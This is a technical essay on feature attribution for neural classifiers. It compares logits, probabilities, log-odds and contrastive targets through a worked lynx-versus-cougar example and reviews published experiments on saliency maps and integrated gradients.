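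The log-probability solves half of the problem, because its gradient lacks the factor p_c and so does not vanish when the class is unlikely. In the enlarged classifier, the keyboard's probability is about two in a billion and its gradients are practically zero, but the gradients of its log-probability are −15 for fur and −5 for tufts. These correctly show that both features count heavily against the keyboard. When a network is confidently wrong, this helps a developer see what counted against the right class.

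However, the log-probability also saturates when the class is almost certain. As p_c approaches 1, the feature's effect on the class logit and its weighted average effect become nearly equal, so their difference shrinks towards zero. For the lynx in the enlarged classifier, the log-probability's gradients are as tiny as the probability's. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives the same limitation for tracing language models' predictions to their training data. The gradient of the log-probability shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, while the gradient of the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), with respect to the logits stays away from zero. In the enlarged classifier, the log-odds of lynx have a gradient of 10 for tufts and 0.0007 for fur, so fur still gets almost no credit when cougar is the only serious rival.

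Cai's remedy is to explain the sum of the logit and the log-probability, z_c + log p_c. For the axolotl, nearly all of the map comes from the logit. For the cat and the boxer, the combined map stays on the cat. Cai says the sum combines the advantages of both targets and avoids their drawbacks, but the lynx is a counterexample. The gradients of the sum are 3.048 for fur and 1.250 for tufts, so fur still ranks first, as it does for the logit.

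### The case for each target

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* made an early argument for using logits, though for generating images rather than for feature attribution. Besides producing saliency maps, that work generated images to represent what a network has learned about a class. The procedure started from a blank image and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the class's logit, with a penalty for large pixel values. If it had maximised the class's probability, it could have done so by lowering the logits of other classes instead of drawing the class in question. Images made by maximising the probability were also less visually striking.

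This is a good reason when the aim is to produce a typical picture of a goose. It is much weaker when the aim is to explain a decision, because a feature that lowers the other classes' scores also helps the class to win. The same paper also used the raw score for its saliency maps, but gave no separate argument for doing so. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which traces a language model's output to its internal components, acknowledges that because its method attributes logits, it misses suppressive mechanisms, such as attention heads that lower the scores of candidate names when the model completes a sentence.

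A better argument for logits is that they don't saturate at the softmax, and for a linear model like ours, their attributions don't depend on how confident the classifier is. A developer who wants to know what evidence the network found for "lynx", regardless of its score for "cougar", might reasonably choose to explain the logit. But predictions alone don't determine a single logit, because adding the same input-dependent amount to every logit changes its gradient but not the probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) used this to distort a network's logit-based heat maps while leaving its probability-based maps unchanged.

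The developers of integrated gradients recommend the probability. Their guide states that the attribution "must be computed from this softmax output and not the 'logits' tensor", according to Lightrun's *Comment on IG tutorial on text*, a copy of a GitHub discussion. Their original paper offers some support for this. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is near zero, so that the attributions can be read as dividing up the output itself. With a thousand classes, a probability near zero has an obvious meaning, but a logit of zero does not. (With only three classes, even our neutral baseline has a lynx probability of a third.)

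Lerma and Lucas also argue from how classifiers are trained. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p_c when a single class c is correct. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of p_c divided by −p_c, so a feature affects the loss only through p_c, the probability of the correct class. The logit of that class doesn't capture the whole effect, because the loss also depends on every other logit. They conclude that the probabilities are the network's intended outputs and the logits are an intermediate step.

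The argument seems sound, but it supports the log-probability at least as well as the probability, since the loss is the negative log-probability. It also doesn't address saturation. Lerma and Lucas accept this, and their advice depends on the attribution method. Grad-CAM and other methods prone to vanishing gradients may do better with logits, while path methods such as integrated gradients may give more robust results with probabilities. They also suggest testing log-probabilities further.

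That division makes sense for someone who has already chosen a method, but it makes the question depend on the method. For the photograph, it would mean using Grad-CAM to explain what supports the lynx logit and integrated gradients to explain what makes "lynx" probable. The two maps could then disagree even if both methods worked perfectly. It seems better to choose the target first and then a method that can explain it.

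### Whether integrated gradients can use logits

Integrated gradients can be computed for a logit, as in the earlier lynx example, but Lerma and Lucas also make the stronger claim that the method "cannot use pre-softmax scores without losing the property of being model-agnostic".

The original paper is ambiguous about whether the explained output can be a logit. Its definition of attribution assumes outputs between 0 and 1, which excludes most logits. But its completeness result covers any real-valued function that is differentiable almost everywhere, and the integral does not require outputs to be at most 1. Linearity and symmetry also hold for logits.

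Integrated gradients on the logits can violate implementation invariance, but only if two networks count as the same classifier whenever they give the same probabilities for every input. Such networks can have different logits, so integrated gradients may give them different attributions. If the logit is instead the function to be explained, the networks compute different functions and may properly receive different attributions. The method can therefore use logits, and the claim is better understood as an objection to logits as a target. That objection applies equally to ordinary gradients.

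### What people use

Logits are still the usual choice for gradient maps. Cai reports that most methods in the Grad-CAM family use them, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) describes logit gradients as more common in the field. That paper uses log-probabilities because its theory links the stability of attributions to how networks train.

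For language models, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary from the predicted word's logit, then trace the result back to the input. They want to measure what raises the word's probability, but the average is unweighted, so an implausible word counts as much as a close rival. In our photograph example, this method gives fur and tufts attributions of 1 each, which match neither those for the logit nor those for the probability.

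For integrated gradients, the target can depend on the software:

- Interpreto's *Integrated Gradients* documentation lists logits as the default, with probabilities and log-probabilities as options.
- The example classifier in Captum's *Integrated Gradients* guide ends in a softmax, so the method explains a probability. According to the GitHub discussion, though, Captum's tutorial on film reviews used logits, and a user asked whether it should follow the developers' recommendation.
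- An example from Seldon wraps a text classifier so that its logits pass through a softmax first.
- Xplique's *IntegratedGradients* lets the user choose the output layer, before or after the softmax.

Two people who both report using "integrated gradients" may therefore have explained different quantities without knowing it.

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced the straight path of integrated gradients with one that introduces an image's dominant structure first and its fine detail later. They normally explain the probability of the predicted class, but as a check they reran their method on the raw logit in all nine combinations of three image datasets and three networks.

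Their main measure, DiffID, is the difference between the results of two tests, and a higher score is better. One test adds pixels to an image in order of attributed importance and records how quickly the network's confidence rises. The other removes them and records how quickly it falls. Switching to logits lowered the score in all nine settings, by an average of 0.129, which is nearly a third of the method's average score of 0.405 with probabilities. The ranking of the attribution methods stayed the same.

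This is good evidence that, for these networks, logit attributions are worse than probability attributions at identifying which pixels change the probability. It is weaker evidence that they are worse explanations in general, because the test measures confidence, which is what the probability attributions explain. A test that measured changes in the logit might favour logit attributions. A fairer comparison needs a model whose important features are known beforehand.

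Kim and colleagues attribute the result to saturated logits, which they say produce vanishing or unstable gradients. That explanation is doubtful, because when a network's earlier layers flatten a logit, they also flatten the probability, and the softmax then adds saturation of its own. A simpler reason, based on the lynx example, may be that features such as fur raise the logits of several likely classes together. These features rank high for the logit but have little effect on the probability, so adding or removing them early gives a low score.

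## Why a single logit is not fixed by the classifier's predictions

Fur adds the same amount to the lynx and cougar logits. Another feature could add the same amount to every logit. That feature would not change any probability, but its attribution for a single logit would still be nonzero. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) use this fact to make a general argument against explaining single logits.

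### The argument

1. Because softmax is shift-invariant, adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, for every input x. The function can be anything that depends on the input, not just a constant.
2. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so the loss and its gradient stay the same too.
3. The gradient of each separate logit does change, from ∇z_i to ∇z_i + ∇g.
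4. Since g is arbitrary, the right choice of g gives a logit any gradient at all, while the classifier goes on making the same predictions with the same confidence.

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". The algebra is correct, but the conclusion follows only if the attribution is supposed to explain the predictions. A logit attribution can still correctly show how a particular network computes its lynx logit. It is a mistake to treat this as the reason the network predicts "lynx", because another network could make exactly the same predictions with a very different lynx logit.

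Srinivas and Fleuret also warn about gradients of the loss. Adding a rapidly oscillating function, ε · sin(mx), changes the loss by at most ε but can change its slope by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the slope can change by 10. This result is weaker than the one about logits because the original and modified losses differ slightly, and the problem mostly affects methods that rely on the slope at a single point. Occlusion compares two values of the loss, so its result would change by at most 0.002 in this example.

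### Four versions of the lynx classifier

Suppose the photograph was taken in snow, and the classifier has a third feature, snow, with a weight of zero for every class. Each row of the table adds the same function to all three logits. The attributions are for the lynx logit, with a baseline of no fur, no tufts and no snow.

| Added to every logit | Logits (lynx, cougar, keyboard) | Probability of lynx | Attributions (fur, tufts, snow) |
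|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 3, 1, 0 |
| −3 · fur | 1, −1, −3 | 0.867 | 0, 1, 0 |
| +10 · snow | 14, 12, 10 | 0.867 | 3, 1, 10 |
| −5 · fur − 5 · tufts | −6, −8, −10 | 0.867 | −2, −4, 0 |

In the second row, fur's attribution is zero. In the third row, snow is by far the most important feature, although adding or removing snow changes no probability for any input. Besides gradients, the problem affects integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values, which all give these same numbers because the logits are linear. Completeness doesn't single out a correct row either, since the attributions in each row add up exactly to the change in that row's lynx logit.

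In the last row, both features that supported the lynx count against it. In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) call this "sign collapse" and list it separately from the additive shift, although it is the same shift with a larger negative amount. It can erase evidence from heat maps that discard negative values. In the earlier Grad-CAM example, the cells for the head and body had values of 2.5 and 1.5. This shift would change them to −5 and −1, so the final ReLU would leave the map blank.

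The predictions constrain attribution maps even less than they constrain logits. In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, Setpal and Liu (2026) study HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM whose cells add up to the logit. They prove that adding the same grid of numbers to every class's map leaves the prediction unchanged. For a 7 × 7 map, this means 49 numbers can be chosen freely. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* showed the effect on VGG19, a standard image network.

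### Whether training settles the matter

Training with plain cross-entropy does not pick out a sensible version of the logits, because the loss is the same for every version that gives the same predictions. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits add up to zero, so in a linear last layer, ordinary gradient descent leaves the average of the classes' weight vectors at its random starting value.

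Training often includes other loss terms that do depend on the shift. A penalty on large weights pulls the average vector towards zero. Some language models also use a "z-loss", a penalty on the squared logarithm of the softmax denominator. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) notes that subtracting the average vector changes this penalty but not the cross-entropy. The training loss is therefore strictly unchanged only when it is plain cross-entropy. The extra terms still don't make a single logit a better explanation, because they favour some versions over others for reasons such as small weights or numerical stability, which have nothing to do with why an animal is a lynx.

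The shared part can also be large in practice. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the average logit diverged at high learning rates when nothing restrained it. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found a mean cosine similarity of 0.518 between a trained language model's output vectors, one for each vocabulary item, and their average. A value of 0 would mean no shared direction, and 1 would mean that all the vectors point the same way.

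Engineers also change the shared part deliberately. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores et al., 2026) subtracts a multiple of the average output vector from every output vector before storing the weights at lower precision. For the language model Phi-4-mini, subtracting four times the average best preserved the predictions at lower precision. The subtraction by itself leaves the next-word probabilities exactly the same, but it could greatly change an attribution for one word's logit.

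### Logits as a model of the data

Logit gradients in trained image networks often highlight the object that a person would point to. This is an objection to the claim that the gradients are arbitrary, since arbitrary gradients ought to look arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret raise this objection and answer that the logits also act as a model of what the images in each class look like.

The idea is to define a joint probability of image and class from the logits:

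p(x, y = i) = exp(z_i(x)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Working out the probability of the class given the image then gives back the ordinary softmax, so this is a legitimate way to read any softmax classifier. The probability of an image given its class is also proportional to exp(z_i(x)), so its logarithm has the same gradient as the logit:

∇ log p(x | y = i) = ∇z_i(x)

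Under this interpretation, a logit gradient points towards images more typical of the class. Srinivas and Fleuret call the resulting model the implicit density model.

For the original two-feature classifier, the lynx logits of the four possible inputs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. If we treat these as unnormalised log-probabilities, they imply that 70 per cent of lynx pictures show fur and tufts, 26 per cent fur alone, 3 per cent tufts alone and 1 per cent neither. Fur appears in 95 per cent of them, so it contributes a lot to making a picture typical of lynxes. Subtracting 3 · fur from every class's logit lowers that share to 50 per cent. Adding 10 · snow to every class's logit implies that a lynx picture is about 22,000 times as likely to show snow as not. Neither shift changes the classifier's predictions. They change only what the logits imply about how common each kind of picture is, and cross-entropy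 training doesn't reward getting that right.

The hypothesis, then, is that logit gradients look sensible when the implicit density happens to resemble the real distribution of images. To test it, Srinivas and Fleuret trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, in four ways:

- **Standard training** used the usual loss.
- **Score-matching** added a term that brings the implicit density closer to the data. The term is the average over training images of trace(∇² log p) + ½‖∇ log p‖², which is small when the density peaks at real images and is nearly flat there. The first part measures curvature and is expensive to compute, so they estimated it from how much the logit changed when they added slight noise to the image.
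- **Anti-score-matching** pushed the curvature the other way, up to a limit, to make the density worse.
- **Gradient-norm regularisation** penalised only large gradients.

They then generated pictures from each network by starting with random inputs and repeatedly adjusting them to raise a class's logit. The "GAN-test" score was the accuracy with which a separately trained classifier recognised the intended class.

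| Training | Classification accuracy | GAN-test score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Score-matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Gradient-norm regularisation | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The gradients followed a similar pattern. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels that the gradients ranked as least important and measured the network's remaining accuracy. They advise against measuring the change in the logit because that would again test the implicit density. Gradients from the score-matched and gradient-norm networks did best, and those from the anti-score-matched network did worst.

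This also held when they used all four networks' gradients to choose which pixels to replace for the standard network. So two other networks' gradients explained the standard network better than its own did. That fits the density account, since a good picture of the object is useful for any network that relies on it. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the gradient to learn about one particular model.

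### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment shows that changing the training can improve or ruin both the generated pictures and the gradients. It gives much less support to the claim that density explains the gradients of ordinary networks. The standard network assigned a higher density to noisy images than to real ones, so its density fits the real distribution poorly. None of the generated pictures looked realistic, even those from the best networks.

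It is also unclear that density is the cause. Gradient-norm regularisation got the highest score though it was not designed to model density, and score-matching also penalises gradient size, so smoother gradients might account for both improvements. The ranking of these two methods is also fragile. When Srinivas and Fleuret varied the two settings of score-matching, networks with 71 to 76 per cent accuracy had GAN-test scores from 41 to 86 per cent, and some scored below the standard network. They also leave open why standard training would produce a realistic density, though they suggest that gradient descent might implicitly penalise large gradients.

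A later paper, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023), suggests that robustness plays a role. It compared the gradients of image classifiers with density gradients estimated by a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. The resemblance grew as training made the classifiers less sensitive to small changes in the image, up to an intermediate level. Training beyond that level reduced both the resemblance and the accuracy. Classifiers with little or no such training did not show the resemblance.

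Srinivas and colleagues propose "off-manifold robustness" as the explanation, meaning that changes that make an image unrealistic affect the classifier's output less than changes that turn it into another realistic image. A very small change affects the output in proportion to the slope in that direction, so a classifier that hardly responds to unrealistic changes must have a gradient that points mostly along realistic ones. They also argue that an ideal classifier's gradient follows only the parts of the image that distinguish the classes, such as the animal but not the background. Off-manifold robustness fits the evidence better than the original density account, but it mainly explains robustly trained networks. It only partly explains the sensible-looking gradients of ordinary networks, which prompted the objection.

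Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients, or to use them only on networks trained with gradient-norm regularisation or score-matching. The advice to avoid them follows from their argument, but the exception is less convincing for explaining a decision. Even with a perfect density model, logit gradients would give fur credit for being typical of lynxes when it does nothing to separate them from cougars.

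### Centring the logits

The simplest way to remove the freedom is to subtract the average logit from each one, as Chen and colleagues did for a language model's vocabulary:

z̃_c = z_c − (1/K) Σ_k z_k

where K is the number of classes. Any function added to every logit is also added to the average, so it cancels. The average of the three original logits is 2 · fur, and every version in the earlier table has the same centred lynx logit, fur + tufts, so snow gets no credit. Setpal and Liu prove the same for heat maps when they subtract the average map over all classes. Subtracting another class's map also works, and gives a contrastive explanation.

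Unlike raw logits, centred logits can be computed from the predictions alone. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) points out that centring the log-probabilities gives the same numbers as centring the logits. The photograph's log-probabilities are about −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. Subtracting their average gives 2, 0 and −2, as does centring the logits 4, 2 and 0. This is useful when a company lets outsiders see a language model's log-probabilities but not its logits.

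Other studies of how language models work internally also centre logits. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) does so before measuring how much each layer contributes to the predicted word. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studies how later parts of a network compensate when researchers disable an earlier part, and it centres logits because of shift-invariance. It acknowledges that centring hides any compensation that raises all logits equally, but such a change wouldn't affect the probabilities.

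Centring must be applied to the values that enter the softmax. Some language models squash their logits with a function such as tanh just before the softmax, and Kadav and colleagues note that subtracting a shared amount before the squashing does change the predictions.

More seriously, the average depends on which classes the designer included, so irrelevant classes can change the unique answer that centring gives. Suppose the lynx classifier also had 97 classes of household objects, each with a logit fixed at −10. Their combined probability for the photograph would be less than 0.01 per cent, so the predictions would hardly change. But the average weight on fur would fall from 2 to 0.06, and centring would now give fur 2.94 and tufts 1.

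A single centred logit also doesn't determine the probability of its class, which depends on the other logits too. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) avoids this problem by attributing all the probabilities together. Each feature receives one relative factor per class instead of a single number. In the lynx example, fur multiplies the relative probabilities of lynx, cougar and keyboard by 20.1, 20.1 and 1, while tufts multiply them by 2.7, 0.37 and 1. These factors show that fur distinguishes the animals from the keyboard and that tufts distinguish lynx from cougar. But with a thousand classes, each feature would have a thousand factors, and someone would still have to choose which ones to look at.

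The freedom may also interfere with training methods that use heat maps to steer a network towards the object and away from the background. A network could satisfy such a method partly by shifting all its maps together, without changing what it relies on. Setpal and Liu suspect that this happens with GALS, which steers Grad-CAM maps. On a two-class bird dataset with unfamiliar backgrounds, GALS raised accuracy from 41.7 to 54.5 per cent. On ImageNet, which has many more classes, accuracy on pictures with replaced backgrounds fell from 74.8 to 73.8 per cent. Their own method, which steers differences between class maps, reached 73.3 per cent on the birds and 75.8 per cent on ImageNet. The explanation is plausible but uncertain, because with finer maps GALS slightly improved on standard training for ImageNet too.

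### Sigmoid heads

Another remedy is to explain separate sigmoid outputs, because adding 10 to every score changes each output. Oh and Noh apply this to networks that already have a softmax. They copy the classification head (the layers after the last feature maps), give the copy fresh weights, and train it as a separate binary classifier for each class while the rest of the network stays frozen. Each ImageNet picture is a positive example for one class and a negative example for the other 999, so they give positive examples more weight. They still use the softmax head to make the prediction, then use the sigmoid head to produce the heat map for the predicted class.

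To test the maps, Oh and Noh kept only the highlighted parts of each picture and recorded how far the class score fell, a measure called Average Drop. For class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, Average Drop on bird pictures improved from 44.2 to 13.9 per cent in a ResNet-50 network. It got worse in 3 of 20 comparisons, although Oh and Noh describe the improvement as "without exception or trade-offs". In one of the three, CAM on car pictures in a VGG-16 network, it rose from 31.5 to 43.6 per cent. The results for locating objects on ImageNet were also mixed. With Grad-CAM, the share of pictures with both the right class and a good enough bounding box rose from 37.0 to 44.7 per cent in VGG-16 but fell from 41.1 to 40.3 per cent in ResNet-50.

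Even with a large improvement, the map would still explain the new sigmoid head rather than the softmax head that made the prediction. The two heads share the same features but can weight them differently. If the softmax head relied on snow to recognise lynxes and the sigmoid head relied on tufts, the map would highlight the tufts and miss the snow. The method may be good for finding objects in pictures, but it is a doubtful way to find out why the original classifier chose a class.

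### The loss used to train the last layer

A more direct approach is to train the prediction head with separate sigmoids from the start. *How to Probe* (2025) examined this choice for linear probes, which are single final layers trained on a frozen network. Its test arranges pictures of different classes in a grid and measures how much of the attribution for a class falls on the right picture. Two probes that differed only by a shift, and so had identical softmax losses, scored 65.7 and 11.9 per cent.

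The binary loss, which adds up the losses of the separate yes-or-no answers, can change when every class's score shifts by the same amount. In the lynx classifier, adding 10 · snow to every score leaves the softmax loss for the photograph in snow at 0.14 but raises the binary loss from 2.8 to 22, because the shifted scores amount to a confident "yes" for cougar and keyboard as well as lynx. Training with the binary loss therefore discourages weights that raise every class's score and favours features specific to each class.

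In *How to Probe*, probes trained with the binary loss produced better-localised attributions, but the benefit depended on the attribution method and the network. For input times gradient and Grad-CAM, the gains were consistent only in B-cos networks, which are designed to reduce to a single linear function for any given input. The binary loss also changes the classifier's task to distinguishing each class from everything else in the training data. An attribution for the lynx score can therefore still credit fur for ruling out keyboards, even when the only real doubt is between a lynx and a cougar.

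## Explaining why one class was predicted rather than another

When the only plausible classes are lynx and cougar, a person usually wants to know why the classifier chose lynx over cougar. Pointing to the animal's fur doesn't explain that choice, because both animals have fur. A contrastive explanation attributes the model's preference for one class over one or more others, called foils. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) cites work in philosophy and the social sciences on how people explain things to each other. People tend to answer "why P rather than Q?" instead of listing every cause of P.

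Ordinary attribution maps often can't explain why a model predicted one class rather than another, because the maps for two classes look much the same. *CASE* (2025) tests for this by explaining the same image for two class labels and counting how many of the top-ranked features appear in both maps. A method fails if it highlights the same regions whatever the label. Most of the five widely used methods tested failed, across four network architectures and two datasets.

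### Four kinds of contrast

Write A_i(c) for the attribution of feature i to the logit of class c, t for the class to be explained, and K for the number of classes. There are four common ways to bring in the other classes:

- The pairwise contrast subtracts the attribution for one foil s, which the user picks: A_i(t) − A_i(s).
- The mean contrast subtracts the average over all the other classes: A_i(t) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{s≠t} A_i(s).
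- The max contrast is a pairwise contrast whose foil is the highest-scoring class other than t.
- The weighted contrast, from Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, subtracts a weighted average: A_i(t) − Σ_{s≠t} α_s · A_i(s), where α_s = exp(z_s) / Σ_{k≠t} exp(z_k).

The weight α_s is a softmax over the foils alone, so it equals p_s / (1 − p_t), the foil's share of the probability not assigned to t. For our photograph, cougar has a weight of 0.88 and keyboard 0.12. Fur therefore gets 3 − 0.88 · 3 = 0.36, and tufts get 1 + 0.88 = 1.88.

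In all four contrasts, the weights on the foils add up to one, so any function added to every logit cancels and snow gets no attribution. The contrasts differ in how they treat unlikely classes. The last column of the table adds the 97 household objects from the earlier example.

| Target | Three classes (fur, tufts) | With 97 unlikely classes added |
|---|---|---|
| Lynx logit alone | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
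| Pairwise, against cougar | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Pairwise, against keyboard | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Mean contrast | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.97, 1.01 |
| Max contrast | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.36, 1.88 | 0.36, 1.88 |

With a hundred classes, the mean contrast, like centring, gives nearly the same result as the plain logit. Wang and Wang found that, for a classifier of 200 kinds of bird, the mean-contrast maps were nearly identical to ordinary Grad-CAM maps, because the calculation divides each rival class's map by 199.

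The max contrast leaves out every class ranked below second. The maps for the two leading classes are exact opposites, so the second one adds no information. In one of Wang and Wang's pictures, the bird's head counted towards both the top class, groove-billed ani, and the third, shiny cowbird. The weighted contrast showed that the head counted more towards the cowbird, but the max contrast did not.

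### The weighted contrast and the probability

The weights look like one reasonable choice among many, but they follow from the softmax. The derivative of a class's probability, given earlier, subtracts a weighted average over all the classes, including t itself. Taking t out of that average leaves

∂p_t/∂x_j = p_t · ((1 − p_t) · ∂z_t/∂x_j − Σ_{s≠t} p_s · ∂z_s/∂x_j)

Now take out a factor of 1 − p_t. Each p_s becomes p_s / (1 − p_t), which is α_s:

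∂p_t/∂x_j = p_t (1 − p_t) · (∂z_t/∂x_j − Σ_{s≠t} α_s · ∂z_s/∂x_j)

The expression in the last bracket is the weighted contrast of the logit gradients. For the photograph, p_t(1 − p_t) is 0.115. Multiplying 0.36 and 1.88 by this factor gives 0.041 and 0.217, the gradients of the lynx probability found earlier. The factor is the same for every feature, so a plain gradient map of the probability is already a weighted contrast, up to scale. The same is true of gradient times input and of Grad-CAM without its final ReLU.

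Dividing both sides by p_t(1 − p_t) shows that the weighted contrast is exactly the gradient of log(p_t / (1 − p_t)), the log-odds of the class against all the others together. Samek and colleagues explained this quantity for the passenger car. It is also the more convenient target in practice, because one backward pass gives the contrast against all the other classes at once, and the numbers don't shrink toward zero when the classifier is confident.

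*CLIMAX* (Nanavati and Prasad, 2023) adapts LIME to the same target. One version fits LIME's linear formula to the log-odds, and another fits a logistic regression directly. Both need altered copies of the input on both sides of the decision, so the method adds noise and resamples until the other classes are reasonably represented. For our photograph, an equally weighted fit to the log-odds of all four masked copies gives 0.92 for fur and 1.65 for tufts. Fur scores higher than in the gradient version because some copies have no fur or no tufts, and the keyboard is a stronger alternative for those copies.

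For path methods, explaining the probability is not equivalent to taking the weighted contrast of the logit maps. Wang and Wang extend the equivalence to integrated gradients by pointing out that, in a ReLU network without constant terms, integrated gradients from a zero baseline reduce to gradient times input. This is true of the logits but not of the probability, because the softmax is nonlinear and the probability's gradient changes along the path. The lynx classifier has no constant terms, yet the ratio of the attribution for tufts to that for fur is less than 2 to 1 with integrated gradients of the probability and more than 5 to 1 with the weighted contrast.

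### Blurring parts of birds

Wang and Wang tested the idea on networks fine-tuned to recognise birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars, where many classes look alike. They used only images whose second-ranked class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two classes, they computed a Grad-CAM map without the final ReLU, so that the map could have negative regions. They kept either the positive or the negative regions and blurred the rest of the image. Then they measured the class's relative probability, which is its share of the top two classes' combined probability.

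These are the results for the CUB-200 bird dataset:

| Class explained | Before blurring | Positive regions kept (logit map, weighted map) | Negative regions kept (logit map, weighted map) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-ranked | 0.710 | 0.752, 0.845 | 0.440, 0.248 |
| Second-ranked | 0.290 | 0.406, 0.776 | 0.418, 0.137 |

In the second row, keeping the regions marked as supporting the second-ranked bird raised its relative probability to 0.41 with the logit map and 0.78 with the weighted map. Keeping the regions that the logit map marked as counting against that bird raised it to 0.42, so the sign of the logit map gave practically no information about which regions favoured the bird over its rival. The logit maps did better on the other four datasets, where keeping the positive regions gave 0.54 to 0.67, but the weighted maps reached 0.81 to 0.89.

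They also tested nine networks on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, changing every pixel slightly in the direction given by the sign of each explanation. Changes based on the weighted contrast raised the target class's probability and the accuracy the most. But larger logits did not reliably bring higher probabilities or better accuracy.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated much of this with their own code. The blurring results reproduced well. For the second-ranked birds, the relative probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with the logit map and to 0.759 with the weighted map. They blurred the same number of pixels for both methods, so the difference can't be explained by one map keeping more of the picture. The nudging results also followed the original pattern.

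In the reproduction, ordinary Grad-CAM heat maps had much larger negative areas than positive ones, whereas Wang and Wang had reported the opposite. Eriksson and colleagues suspect the two teams drew the maps differently, but the original paper gives too little detail to check.

They also found mistakes in the description of the nudging test. The corrected procedure starts from the original image x⁰ and repeats two steps N times:

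x^{n+1} ← x^n + (ε/N) · sign(φ(x^n))

x^{n+1} ← clamp(x^{n+1}, max(x⁰ − ε, 0), min(x⁰ + ε, 1))

Here φ is the explanation, and the clamp keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1. The original paper swapped the minimum and maximum, which would have let a pixel take any value from 0 to 1. It also gave ε as 0.001, but Wang and Wang used 0.003. These look like errors in the write-up rather than the experiment, since the corrected version gives similar results.

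A more serious complaint from Eriksson and colleagues is that the tests measure the probability and the weighted contrast explains the probability, so its better performance is "very expected". That result was not quite guaranteed, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and blurring half a picture is a large change. But the experiment can't show that the weighted contrast is the better explanation for someone who wants to understand something other than the probability.

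The benefit also depends on the decision being close. When Eriksson and colleagues used only birds whose second-ranked class had a probability below 0.1, the top class had an average relative probability of 0.985. Keeping only its positive regions left this at 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the weighted one. They attribute this to the remaining probability being spread over several unlikely classes, whose maps largely cancel. That seems right, and it implies that high confidence alone does not blunt the contrast. The enlarged lynx classifier gives its top class a probability near 1, but its contrast stays sharp because cougar holds nearly all of the remaining probability.

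### Making classes compete for each pixel

Another approach uses the foils' maps to decide which pixels to keep, instead of subtracting them. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, compute gradient times input for every class. They keep a pixel with a positive score for the target class only if no other class has a higher score there, and a pixel with a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. They set all other pixels to zero.

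Many saliency maps hardly change when researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones, a known problem that Gupta and Arora wanted to fix. With random weights, gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird, while their competitive map went almost blank. They explain that each of k classes is then equally likely to give a pixel its highest score, so the target class scores highest at only about one pixel in k, or one in 1,000 on ImageNet. The blank map therefore follows largely from the arithmetic of the competition between classes, and is weak evidence that the trained network's map is faithful. The evidence for the quality of maps from trained networks is also only visual.

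Gupta and Arora mention in a footnote that gradients of the softmax outputs "did not yield good methods" in their experiments. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and Wang's results, but the footnote gives no details. Part of the reason may be that these gradients nearly vanish when predictions are confident.

Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, use a softer competition. They blame unspecific attribution maps mainly on the use of logits as the target. The March 2025 draft by Walter and colleagues sets out the procedure in three steps:

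1. Compute an attribution map H_c for every class c in some chosen set.
2. At each pixel, apply a softmax across the classes' attributions: M_c = exp(H_c / 0.1) / Σ_k exp(H_k / 0.1). Dividing by 0.1 exaggerates the differences, so M_c is close to 1 where class c clearly leads.
3. Multiply H_c by M_c, and set the pixel to zero unless M_c exceeds an equal share (one divided by the number of classes) by more than 0.01.

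With all three classes of the lynx classifier, fur has attributions of 3, 3 and 0, so lynx and cougar each get half of it. This is more than an equal share of one third, so fur stays in the lynx map with a value of 3 · 0.5 = 1.5. Tufts have attributions of 1, −1 and 0, so lynx gets practically all of them and they keep their value of 1. The draft presents this as an advantage over subtraction, since evidence common to lynx and cougar does not disappear. But if the set contains only lynx and cougar, an equal share is one half, so fur drops to zero.

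The draft suggests three ways to choose the set: the classes the user cares about, the most probable classes plus the least probable one, or only the most and least probable. The last option would compare the lynx with the keyboard and give fur full credit.

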